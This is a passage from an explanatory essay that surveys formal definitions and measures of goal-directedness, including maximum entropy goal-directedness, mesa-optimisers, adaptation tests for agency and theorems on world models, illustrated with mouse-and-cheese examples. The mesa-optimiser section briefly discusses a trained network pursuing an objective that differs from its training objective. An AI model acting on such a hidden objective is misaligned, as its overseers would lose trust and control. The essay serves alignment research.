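We can read these figures as evidence. On average, each run with the 80 per cent mouse multiplies the odds that it is after cheese, rather than moving at random, by about 1.2. Starting from even odds, it takes about 24 runs to reach 100 to 1. With the perfect mouse the odds double each run, so seven runs are enough.

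### What raises and lowers the score

Multiplying the utilities by a constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves MEG unchanged. Doubling them, so that the cheese is worth +2 and its absence −2, halves the best $\beta$ and leaves the prediction the same. An earlier method, from research on inferring rewards from behaviour, in effect fixes $\beta$ at 1 and lacks this property. Its predictions for the perfect mouse score −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with the doubled ones, so doubling makes the mouse seem more goal-directed even though its behaviour is the same. For the 80 per cent mouse, doubling the utilities lowers the score from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than chance.

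MEG is never negative, because random guessing is always one of the predictions. Its maximum is $\log |A|$ for each decision, so it grows with the number of decisions. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal policy for the utility function. If the 80 per cent mouse faces ten separate choices, it scores 1.9, more than a perfect mouse facing one choice. To compare tasks of different sizes, one could divide the score by the maximum, which gives 28 per cent for the 80 per cent mouse and 100 per cent for the perfect mouse.

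A mouse that moves *away* from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because the best $\beta$ is then $-\log 2$. This makes sense if the question is whether the mouse's behaviour has anything to do with cheese. A strong chess player who loses on purpose to please a child is as goal-directed as one who wins. When the direction matters, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative if a system does worse than chance.

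MEG also depends on what the system can observe. Suppose the mouse can't see the cheese, but always follows a smell that points to the correct side 80 per cent of the time. If the causal model lets the mouse's move depend on where the cheese is, the score is 0.19. If the move depends on the smell instead, the score is 0.69, because following the smell is the best the mouse can do with the information it has. We should prefer the second model, since the mouse goes to the wrong side because the smell misleads it, not because it fails to pursue the cheese.

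*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) allows for limited ability in a different way, by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it used its capabilities fully. Full use scores 1, random performance scores 0, and worse than random performance scores below 0. Arghal and colleagues allow for mistaken beliefs by comparing a language model's moves with both the actual grid and the grid as represented in the model's internal activations.

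### Goals on the way to other goals

Often an observer has no particular utility function in mind. She may suspect that a video recommender is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. She can then choose the target variables, calculate MEG for every utility function that depends on them, and take the highest score. If the system follows instructions, the target variables must include the instruction. For example, a robot that fetches whichever of two blocks someone asks for will seem to choose at random if the utility function depends only on which block the robot fetches.

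This version of the measure leads to a theorem about instrumental goals, the things a system pursues because they lead to something else. Let $T$ be a set of target variables, and suppose that the decisions $D$ affect $T$ only through another set of variables $S$, so that once we know $S$, the decisions tell us nothing more about $T$. Then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D) \le \mathrm{MEG}_S(D).$$

Suppose a mouse can press a lever that delivers cheese 90 per cent of the time, and there is no other way to get any. With utilities of +1 and −1, a pressed lever is worth $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ to a mouse that wants cheese, and an unpressed lever is worth −1. A second mouse that cares only about levers, and gives them these same values, would rank all policies exactly as the first does. Any behaviour that the goal of getting cheese predicts, the goal of pressing the lever predicts equally well. The proof of the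 theorem constructs such a utility function for the general case, by giving each value $s$ of the intermediate variables the average utility of what follows from it:

$$U_S(s) = \sum_t P(t \mid s)\, U_T(t).$$

MacDermott and colleagues call these intermediate targets *pseudo-terminal goals*. The theorem lets an observer find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the long term. If a system is directed at next week's state, it must also be directed at tomorrow's, as long as its influence on next week passes entirely through the variables that describe tomorrow. But this also means that MEG can't show whether the mouse wants cheese or just likes pressing levers. To find out, someone would have to disconnect the lever from the cheese and see whether the mouse keeps pressing it.

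### The algorithm and CliffWorld

When a system makes a series of decisions, the value of a move depends on the moves that come after it. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, using the recursion

$$Q_t(a_t \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_t + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{a'} e^{\beta\, Q_{t+1}(a' \mid s_{t+1})}\right].$$

The value of an action is its immediate utility plus a softened maximum of the values available at the next step. These values replace $EU$ in the formula for $\pi_\beta$. The algorithm then compares the utility the system earns with what $\pi_\beta$ would earn, raising $\beta$ if the system earns more and lowering it if the system earns less. For the 80 per cent mouse, the expected utility at an initial $\beta$ of 1 is 0.76. The mouse earns only 0.6, so $\beta$ falls until it reaches $\log 2$. The prediction score has a single peak as $\beta$ varies, so this procedure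 finds the best $\beta$.

If the utility function is unknown, a neural network can represent it, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with $\beta$. The algorithm may then stop at a local maximum below the global one, so it gives only a lower bound on MEG.

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, the wind has a 30 per cent chance of carrying the agent one square further up than its chosen move would. The goal square is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

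The first experiment mixed random moves into the best policy. With 10 per cent random moves, MEG was 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best utility function that the neural network found. With 50 per cent, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90 per cent both were below 0.1. The scores fell as expected, but 2.4 is surprisingly low for a policy that takes the best action most of the time, given that the best policy for a one-square goal scored 37.8 in the other experiment. The form of $\pi_\beta$ is probably responsible. It implies that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas random moves are as likely at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. To allow for the occasional fall, $\beta$ has to be so low that the policy becomes almost random wherever mistakes matter less. A system may therefore score low only because its mistakes don't follow the pattern that $\pi_\beta$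 assumes.

In the second experiment, the goal region grew from one square to four, and the agent always followed a best policy.

| Length of the goal region | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger region is easier to reach, so more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues report that the score for the actual reward falls as the task gets easier, although it rises slightly at the end. The other score stays high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the actual reward does. The utility function with the highest score can therefore be narrower than the one that produced the policy.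 The search can also miss a better utility function. In the first row, it found nothing better than 34.3 on average, although the network could in principle represent the actual reward, which scored 37.8.

### Missing cheese, a stone, a black hole and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard test this definition with four variations on the mouse. In the first, the maze has no cheese, and hunting and wandering look the same. They object that any agent would then count as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that MEG is 0 when a system's decisions cannot affect the target. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true but doesn't undermine the definition, because random movement scores 0 in every maze. A maze without cheese provides no evidence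 that a mouse wants cheese. If the mouse searches every corner in turn, we can still find evidence of a goal by making the squares it has visited the target.

The cheese-craving stone gets the same result, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge. It has only one possible action at each step, so its maximum score is $\log 1 = 0$.

In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether the result about influence applies here, since the mouse makes choices that lead it through different states, though all have the same utility. But the score is 0 even if the causal diagram has an arrow from the move to the outcome. Every policy has the same expected utility, so the most random policy with that utility is random movement, which predicts the mouse's moves no better than chance. The mouse could score above 0 only if the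 target included its route as well as where it ends up, and the score would then reflect a preference between routes.

The two mice decide simultaneously, and each can smell the cheese and see what the other decides. An arrow therefore runs from each decision to the other, forming a loop, which the causal models that MEG uses cannot contain. The result about influence does not help, because both mice can affect who gets the cheese.

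Neither mouse can react to a decision that the other has not yet made. We can remove this loop by dividing time into small steps, so that each mouse reacts to the other's previous move. To score one mouse, we can then treat the other's policy as part of the environment, like the wind in CliffWorld. The score is valid only while the other mouse keeps that policy. If the first mouse starts to bluff and the second learns to recognise the bluffs, we have to calculate the score again. To avoid this, we would need to know how each mouse would respond to every strategy of the other, and Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the work grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious practical limit for AI agents, which often deal with people and with one another.

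### Choosing what to measure

A device that always moves left is a harder case for MEG than the first three. If the utility function rewards being further left, moving left is the only best action until the device reaches the wall, so every move gets the maximum score of $\log 4$. A ball rolling downhill would score equally well with a utility function that rewards low positions. Orseau and colleagues would classify both as devices, but MEG cannot, because it compares the goal with chance and not with a simpler rule.

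*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) summarises a definition by Vanessa Kosoy that does compare a goal with simpler rules. Roughly, the definition takes the shortest policy that does at least as well as the system by some utility function, and subtracts the length of the utility function from the length of that policy. It then chooses the utility function that makes this difference largest. A policy of moving left takes only a few bits to describe, so the goal of being on the left does not gain a higher score. Because the definition measures only length, the short program that plans by trying everything limits this score too.

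MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG depends heavily on the choice of target variables. If the target variables are a system's own actions, and the system always does the same thing in the same situation, some utility function will reward exactly what it does, so it will get the highest possible score. They therefore see little point in scoring a language model on the text it produces. They avoid this problem by leaving a system's actions out of the target, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. A system may also be strongly directed at something that nobody thought to measure, so a low score does not show that it has no goal. For this reason, they treat MEG as a measure of the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides.

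The score also depends on which situations the system encounters. Two policies may differ only in the starting square, but if that one move sends them to different parts of the grid, their scores may be very different. A goal that predicts behaviour well in one environment may also predict it poorly in another. For example, wanting cheese and liking levers predict different behaviour from the mouse once somebody disconnects the lever.

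An earlier proposal by Zachary Kenton and colleagues deals with such changes directly, by identifying an agent as a system that adapts when the way its environment works changes. But somebody has to label certain variables as mechanisms, and MacDermott and colleagues show that the same mouse counts as an agent or not depending on whether the diagram includes these labels. They suggest that one could instead calculate MEG across deliberately altered environments, but leave this to future work. This seems the most useful extension, since we ascribe goals mainly to predict what a system will do in new situations.

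Even without it, the calculation is demanding. It requires the ability to run other policies in the same environment to see what they would achieve, so records of what the system did are not enough. MacDermott and colleagues also expect that large environments may require too much computation, though their own experiments ran on a laptop.

### Policies that would suit many goals

Xu and Rivera look for a measure that is easier to compute. They ask whether a policy is close to the best one for many different reward functions, especially *sparse* ones, which reward only a few states or transitions. They consider three ways of generating a policy:

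- choosing an action at random for each state;
- drawing a random reward for every state or transition, then finding a policy that is nearly optimal for those rewards;
- doing the same with rewards on only a few states or transitions.

The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi_0$ is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods, for example

$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random rewards})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random actions})}.$$

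Both probabilities are very hard to calculate. Xu and Rivera therefore generate equal numbers of policies by each method and train a classifier to predict which method produced a given policy. If the classifier gives a probability $p$ that $\pi_0$ came from random rewards, Bayes' rule gives $G(\pi_0) = p/(1-p)$. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to a score of 9.

For example, suppose a mouse can enter either a dead end or a room with three corners, and must then stay where it is. A policy specifies whether to enter the room and which corner to choose, so there are six policies, each with a probability of 1/6 if actions are random. The dead end and each corner have random rewards, and each of these four places is equally likely to be the best. Each policy that enters the room is therefore optimal with probability 1/4. Each policy that enters the dead end is optimal with probability only 1/12,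 because the dead end must be the best place overall and the policy must also pick the best of the three corners. The ratio is therefore 1.5 for each policy that enters the room and 0.5 for each policy that enters the dead end.

If the cheese is in the dead end, a mouse that goes straight to it is pursuing its goal as well as any mouse could. It gets the lower score only because fewer possible goals would have led it there. The ratio measures whether a policy resembles what goals in general tend to produce, not whether the system has a particular goal. It may still be useful for finding systems that keep their options open, which is part of why Xu and Rivera propose it.

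Their results fit this interpretation. In random environments with ten states and four actions, the classifier relied most on whether a policy stayed in one state, and next on how many other states it could reach from the states it visited. Policies that stayed put less often and kept more states within reach scored higher. The classifiers could not reliably distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards everywhere.

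The method was harder to validate in Taxi, a standard test environment in which a program learns to pick up and deliver passengers. A classifier learned to distinguish policies trained on sparse random rewards from those trained on dense ones, but tests on other kinds of policy were inconclusive. In one test, Xu and Rivera altered trained policies so that they moved elsewhere in about half the states where they had stayed put. The classifier that distinguished random-reward policies from random-action policies rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals. This result surprised Xu and Rivera and suggests that the classifier was detecting movement rather than the pursuit of a goal.

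Xu and Rivera also trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each solution, and others from only one or ten tokens chosen at random. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could tell these groups apart, even on a different set of problems. Xu and Rivera compare training on few tokens to sparse reward, but the analogy is loose. A sparse reward forces a system to plan several steps ahead, while a model that learns from one random token is still only predicting the next token. The classifier can detect differences in training, but the experiment does not show that the models trained on fewer tokens were more goal-directed.

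## Goals as something inside the system

Daniel Filan's bottle cap example shows the problem with a definition based only on effects. The bottle holds more water with the cap than without it, but the cap would sit the same way on an empty bottle.

Filan didn't find the cap fully convincing by itself, because Yudkowsky can exclude it by pointing out that "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than any goal. He therefore added another example, his liver, which is too complicated to describe briefly. Without it he would die and stop earning, so his bank balance is much higher than it would be if the liver were missing or did something else. Yet his liver is not trying to make him rich. Someone who ascribes goals by how well they predict can answer that the goal "keep the body alive" predicts the liver's chemistry at least as well and doesn't involve money. But that answer gives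 the liver a different goal, whereas Filan's point was that we should first ask what kind of process is going on in it.

A definition can also make the opposite error. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines that he is playing Go and choosing each move to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo stands behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or dies. Removing Filan would therefore raise his side's chance of winning, so a definition that compares the result with and without him implies that he is not optimising for a win.

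Filan also had a practical reason for wanting to look inside the system. Someone who trains a neural network may end up with one that pursues an aim of its own, and would like to know this before running it. Watching its behaviour requires running it, so it would be better to find out by reading the algorithm.

### Search against an objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that runs an internal search. The system generates candidate outputs, plans or policies, scores them against an explicitly represented objective, and picks one that scores highly. Whether a system is an optimiser in this sense depends on the algorithm it physically runs, so one system may be an optimiser while another with the same inputs and outputs is not.

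The cap runs no such algorithm, though its designer did by considering possible lids and choosing one that holds water in. Hubinger and colleagues therefore say that the cap has a purpose but no goal. The same is true of most neural networks that classify images. The training process searches among possible weights for ones that produce few errors, but the finished network just computes a label.

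A trained network might also run a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, and its objective need not match the training objective. They compare this to evolution, which selects for the spread of genes but produced human brains that plan for other things, so people can decide not to have children. They offer the comparison as an illustration and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. They also distinguish the objective used in the search from the *behavioural objective*, which is what an ideal observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Arguably every system has a behavioural objective, though the bottle cap's may be only to behave like a bottle cap.

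Looking inside also helps with Ngo's problem of systems that try to reach a goal and fail. Suppose a mouse confuses left with right. If we could see that it had considered both corridors, scored the one with the cheese higher and then turned the wrong way, we would know both its goal and why it failed to reach it.

Knowing the mechanism can also improve predictions about a system that succeeds. AlphaGo normally combines its policy network with a search, but it can also play with the network alone. It would be difficult to tell the two versions apart from a record of ordinary games. In a very unusual position, though, the search may find a reply that the network's training did not prepare it to find, so someone who knows which version is playing can better predict its move.

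Ngo thinks the definition is promising but has two objections. It is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly, and the definition puts gradient descent, which only makes small improvements to its current position, in the same class as a person making plans. He prefers to describe goal-directedness by a list of abilities, including planning. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

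### Selection and control

Abram Demski thinks this definition covers only one of two things people call optimisation. *Selection vs Control* contrasts an algorithm that looks for good settings of a neural network with a heat-seeking missile. The algorithm tries one setting, gets a score, tries another, and eventually outputs the best it has found. Trying bad settings does no harm. The missile flies only once. Each turn affects which turns are still possible, and the missile can't fly a different course once the result is known.

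Demski calls the first process *selection* and the second *control*. *Control vs Selection* illustrates selection with a device that could teleport its owner to any point in space and back. The owner could find a target by visiting one place after another, whereas the missile has to steer.

The distinction affects how we measure optimisation power. In selection, the list of options is explicit, so we can compare the chosen option with one picked at random. The missile makes only one of its possible flights, so to measure its optimisation power we have to decide which flights were possible and how likely each would have been without guidance. This makes it difficult to choose a baseline.

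A chess program combines control and search. It can't take back a move on the real board, but before each move it tries many in its model of the game. Demski observes that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it. However, the search can be no better than the model. A program with the wrong rules for castling may search thoroughly and still lose, so internal search does not guarantee that the world moves towards the program's objective.

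The search definition rightly excludes the cap, the stone and the ball. But it also excludes the thermostat, which usually represents a target temperature but never considers alternatives, and it excludes the bacterium for the same reason. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is heading, but it runs no search if it calculates its course from a formula. Natural selection tries huge numbers of candidates but represents no objective, so a strict reading of the definition excludes it too, even though Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as their analogy for a process that optimises.

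The verdicts on the missile and the bacterium seem wrong if the point of ascribing a goal is to predict where a system will end up. It is even harder to defend the definition when a formula does exactly the same job as a search. Suppose a shop sells $100 - 2p$ lamps a week at a price of $p$ pounds, so that its weekly revenue is

$$R(p) = p\,(100 - 2p) = 100p - 2p^2.$$

One pricing program calculates the revenue for every price in steps of 50 pence and picks the price with the highest revenue. Another sets the slope of the revenue curve, $100 - 4p$, to zero and solves for $p$. Both arrive at £25. If customers become more sensitive to price and buy only $100 - 4p$ lamps, both programs, given this new formula, change the price to £12.50. Only the first program searches, but ascribing the aim of high revenue to it and not to the second would not help anyone predict the shop's prices.

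A program that finds the square root of two by trying numbers and scoring them qualifies as an optimiser, although it pursues nothing outside its own memory. So the definition identifies an important mechanism, but a system can have that mechanism without having a goal in the world.

Demski is not sure where to draw the line between selection and control, and suggests that they may be ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. The quality of the feedback doesn't separate them, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Neither does whether early choices affect later options. Someone choosing among slot machines with fixed odds can always go back to any of them, but each pull costs real money, so she can't treat it as just a trial. The most promising idea is that only the final result matters in selection, while every step matters in control. But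 natural selection, the most familiar case of selection, never produces a final result.

### Whether the system would adapt

Both pricing programs would change the price if customers responded to it differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this property to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as anything could, but it is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

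They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice on the ground, so it goes the way it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,$$

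and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose that someone lowers $q$ to 0.1. The two chances change places, and a mouse that is after cheese should switch to the left. It should also switch if $q$ stays at 0.9 but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four. A mouse that just likes going right would do neither. The mouse has to be able to learn about the change, for example over many runs, since no agent can adapt to something it has no way of knowing.

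This test can be done without looking inside the mouse, but it shows whether the mouse's policy depends on the consequences of its actions, which is a fact about how the mouse is organised. The test also works for a single choice between two options, where Orseau and colleagues' comparison of descriptions provides little evidence because every description is already short.

The method can also separate ends from means, which MEG could not do. Suppose the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where the mouse goes. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. To check whether cheese is an end, we remove any further effects of getting it and see whether the mouse still responds to changes in where the cheese is. The answer depends on which variables the observer includes. If she leaves the cheese out of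 her model, the method will classify position as what the mouse values.

The bottle cap fails the test, as the rock does, because if the neck of the bottle were wider, the cap would stay as it is and fall in. The thermostat fails too. If someone replaced the heater with a unit that cools the room, the thermostat would switch the unit on when the room was cold and leave it on as the room got colder. The thermostat responds to temperature, but always by the same rule. A device that detected the room getting colder and reversed its rule would pass.

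Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooling unit. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent by their definition. They say the same about programs that learn from reward. The policy is usually frozen after training, so it will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Retraining it in the changed environment, however, would produce a different policy. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, and that the relevant notion of agency often includes that process.

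The difficulty is that the cap then passes too, since designers who knew about the wider neck would have made a wider cap. The table applies both definitions to several cases. Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat and the frozen policy, and the table's other verdicts on adaptation follow from the same reasoning.

| System | Searches against a represented objective | Adapts by itself | Adapts if we include its origin |
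|---|---|---|---|
| Stone in a field | No | No | No |
| Bottle cap | No | No | Yes, through its designers |
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes, through its designers |
| Bacterium | No | Probably only slightly | Yes, over generations |
| Frozen policy without search | No | No | Yes, with retraining |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes, if it receives the new rules | Yes |
| Natural selection | Tries candidates but represents no objective | Yes | Not applicable |

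The cap and the thermostat have the same entry in every column, so neither definition accounts for the intuition that the thermostat is closer to having a goal.

Including the origin also requires us to know what made the system, what information its maker had, and what the maker would have produced in other circumstances. For a neural network, someone with the training code can change the environment and train it again. For a bacterium, we have to guess how evolution would have gone. For a device of unknown origin, we may have no idea. If lightning in a scrapyard assembled an exact copy of a thermostat, the copy would fail even the more generous version of the test, although it would regulate a room just as well. A system's origin is good evidence about what it will do, and better evidence about what its successors will do, but it seems a mistake to make it part of what it means to have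 a goal.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) draws the same contrast but does not consider how the machine was created. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the situation. Under the paper's method, one would examine only the machine and look for a consistent way to interpret its internal states as beliefs about such a problem. However, even a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which it influences the world.

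The adaptation test doesn't fully solve Ngo's problem about failure either. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents correctly if agents respond to every change in the best possible way. A mouse that learns about the ice but works out the wrong response might seem not to care about cheese.

The result can also depend on how finely the analyst divides the system. In a common design for learning programs, one part (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another (the actor) chooses actions based on those predictions. Kenton and colleagues' method identifies both parts as agents, but with everything else held fixed, only the critic responds to changes in how the world works. An analyst who treated the critic as the only agent might conclude that the program is not trying to influence the world, because the critic's only goal is to predict accurately.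 Treating the two parts as a single agent makes it clear that the program tries to influence the world to get reward.

### Whether behaviour implies structure

Suppose someone writes down the move that a chess program would choose in every possible position, then replaces the program with a machine that looks up moves in this table. The machine plays exactly as the program did, but it does not search. So playing well, however consistently, doesn't prove that a player searches.

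The usual reply is that such a table would be impossibly large. Even for a mouse on a board of 64 by 64 squares, a table with an entry for each combination of mouse and cheese positions needs $4{,}096^2$, or about 17 million, entries. With a second piece of cheese, it needs about 69 billion. The rule "move closer to the nearest cheese" produces the same behaviour in a few lines. A system of realistic size that succeeds in many different situations must therefore use something more compact than a lookup table. But this rule doesn't search either, so ruling out the table doesn't show that the system searches.

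Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and Wentworth took up the question in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). Alex Altair led a small team that worked on it in 2024. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* asks whether the systems in a given class that behave like agents also have the structure of agents, and under what conditions. Altair counts behaviour as agent-like if it changes what would happen by default, and as more agent-like the more specific its target. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of hitting a small target. *Agent structure problem* gives the expected answer as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system that behaves like an agent *probably* has the structure of one. "Probably" allows for occasional exceptions, such as lookup tables. The team ran out of time before finding and proving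 a theorem.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves one part of the conjecture, that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. A world model here is an estimate of the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

The agent in their theorem receives a goal and then acts. A goal can be a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between such series, and its *depth* $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest series. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must see the state fully and act without randomness. Its policy then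 determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose the mouse on the ice can go back and try again as often as it likes, and each step succeeds with probability 0.75. If it does as well as possible on goals up to a depth of 151, we can work out that probability from its policy to within 0.05. If it is only half as successful as the best possible mouse, goals up to a depth of 301 give the same accuracy. At a depth of 2, the error could be as large as 0.6, so we would learn almost nothing about the probability from the mouse's policy.

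One can extract the model by giving the agent either-or goals and seeing which option it takes. In a simplified version, the mouse makes 100 attempts to step right. Before it starts, it has to indicate whether it will aim for at most $k$ slips or more than $k$. A mouse that succeeds as often as possible has to pick the more likely option. If it slips a quarter of the time, it will pick "more than $k$" for $k$ up to 24 and "at most $k$" from 25 on. Someone who sees it switch at 25 can infer that its chance of slipping is about a quarter, without measuring the ice or looking inside the mouse.

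The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent works, so it also applies to a lookup table. If the table lists good actions for all these goals, one can extract the same probabilities from it. Similarly, a printed tide table contains information about the moon's motion without calculating it. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. The theorem makes this idea exact, but it does not show that the system performs a search or stores the model in a separate part.

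Richens and colleagues also take the goals as given. They derive a model of the world from a policy and its goals, so their method can't establish whether a system has a goal or which one it has. A thermostat with a single fixed target, or a bacterium that only follows sugar, can't accept the range of goals that the theorem requires.

Agents need no model if their goals must be achieved immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues construct a policy that is optimal for such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so nobody could infer the probabilities from it. Rare events can also be missing from an agent's model. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand, the model of the mouse that handles goals up to a depth of 151 may have an error more than three times as large as that probability.

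In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The models extracted from them still had a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. The original proof covers only environments that the agent observes fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to partially observed environments and partly random behaviour.

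### One goal, many mechanisms

Rajcic and Søgaard raise two objections to looking for goals inside systems. The first is that the same goal can have very different mechanisms behind it. One mouse may remember where the cheese is, another may follow its smell, and a single mouse may do either depending on the wind. The second is that an animal may not need to represent the goal itself in order to reach it. They infer this from research that found brain activity in mice encoding how far the animal has progressed through a task.

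This counts against requiring an explicitly represented objective, and against expecting a detector built for one system to work on another. The mechanism is still relevant. Clocks can use pendulums, quartz or springs, and someone who opens one can discover what makes it keep time, but she can't assume that the next clock will work the same way.

Their second objection is that the environment partly determines what a goal is. A mouse may have learned to look for something yellow in a maze where the only yellow thing is cheese. Examining its brain would reveal a search for yellow, while someone watching it in the maze would say that it is after cheese. An astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus whether or not she knows that they are the same. To say what an internal state refers to, we need to know how it is connected to the world, just as we can't tell from a thermostat's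 mechanism alone whether it regulates a room or a water tank. But the internal state matters too, because knowing that the mouse searches for yellow lets us predict that it will run to a yellow sponge, which we couldn't predict just from watching it find cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tested whether a program could read goals from a network's weights. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks. Both tasks required separating two clouds of points, but the clouds' centres and spreads differed between tasks. They then trained a classifier (a *probe*) to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. With enough networks for a reliable result, neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the choice of probe could explain this, but they think the deeper reason is that networks do not encode goals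 directly.

The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. The weights did determine which task a network had learned, and one could usually have identified the task by checking which points the network classified correctly, so the probes failed to detect information that was there. Such information is generally hard to read from raw weights, because networks with different weights can compute the same thing. For example, a layer's ten hidden units can be arranged in $10!$, or about 3.6 million, orders without changing the network's output. It is also doubtful that separating points is a goal in the relevant sense, since these networks, like Flint's face recogniser, don't steer anything towards a target.

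The result has even less bearing on probes that read activations, the values a network computes while processing a particular input. A researcher can give the same inputs to several networks, or study many activations of a single network, without having to recognise the same mechanism in a thousand unrelated sets of weights. Xu and Rivera's classifiers could identify from activations how models had been trained, though it probably helped that the models were copies of one original. Probes can therefore succeed under conditions that Rajcic and Søgaard did not test. Researchers have since used activation probes on language-model agents.

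An activation probe can mislead by finding information that the network contains but does not use. Richens and colleagues also point out that when researchers train a probe on labelled examples, it may be unclear whether the model of the world is in the network, the probe, or both together. In a stronger test, researchers change the internal state and observe what happens to the behaviour. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests of this kind to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one. With the mouse, a researcher could alter the brain state that seems to represent the cheese's corner while leaving the cheese where it is. If the mouse heads for the corner that the altered state represents, that state helps to steer it, and the researcher can use it to predict where the mouse will go next.

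## Goal-directedness as a cluster of features

Each account so far makes one feature essential, and each classifies some cases in doubtful ways. A definition that requires recovery from disturbances includes the pendulum, and one that requires an internal search excludes the bacterium. One could keep refining the definitions, or treat "goal-directed" as a word like "bird" or "game", which people use without difficulty although no single feature determines when it applies.

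### Words as labels for regions

We can describe any colour on a screen with three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, gives blue as 0:0:5, blue-green as 0:3:2 and red as 5:0:0. If we treat these numbers as positions in a three-dimensional space, we can calculate that blue is about 4.2 units from blue-green and 7.1 from red. Thingspace is an imagined space that extends this idea to everything. Each thing is a point, and each attribute (mass, volume, shape, every letter of its DNA) is a dimension. Two robins lie very close together, a pigeon lies a little further off, a penguin further still, and Abraham Lincoln far from all of them.

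The word "bird" labels a region of this space where many points cluster, with robins and sparrows in the middle and penguins and ostriches towards the edge. There may be no set of properties that everything in the region has and everything outside it lacks. "Feathered flying things" leaves out penguins, but it still directs a listener to the right part of the space, and Yudkowsky asks no more of a definition. Readers of the essay pointed out that mathematics is different, because a triangle has exactly three sides. A formula such as MEG is also exact, but the systems that score highly on it may not be the ones people have in mind when they talk about goals.

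People often label marginal cases by adding an adjective. In the central case, a mother conceives a child, gives birth to it and brings it up. A woman who does only one of these things is a genetic, surrogate or adoptive mother, and nobody needs to decide which of the three is the real mother.

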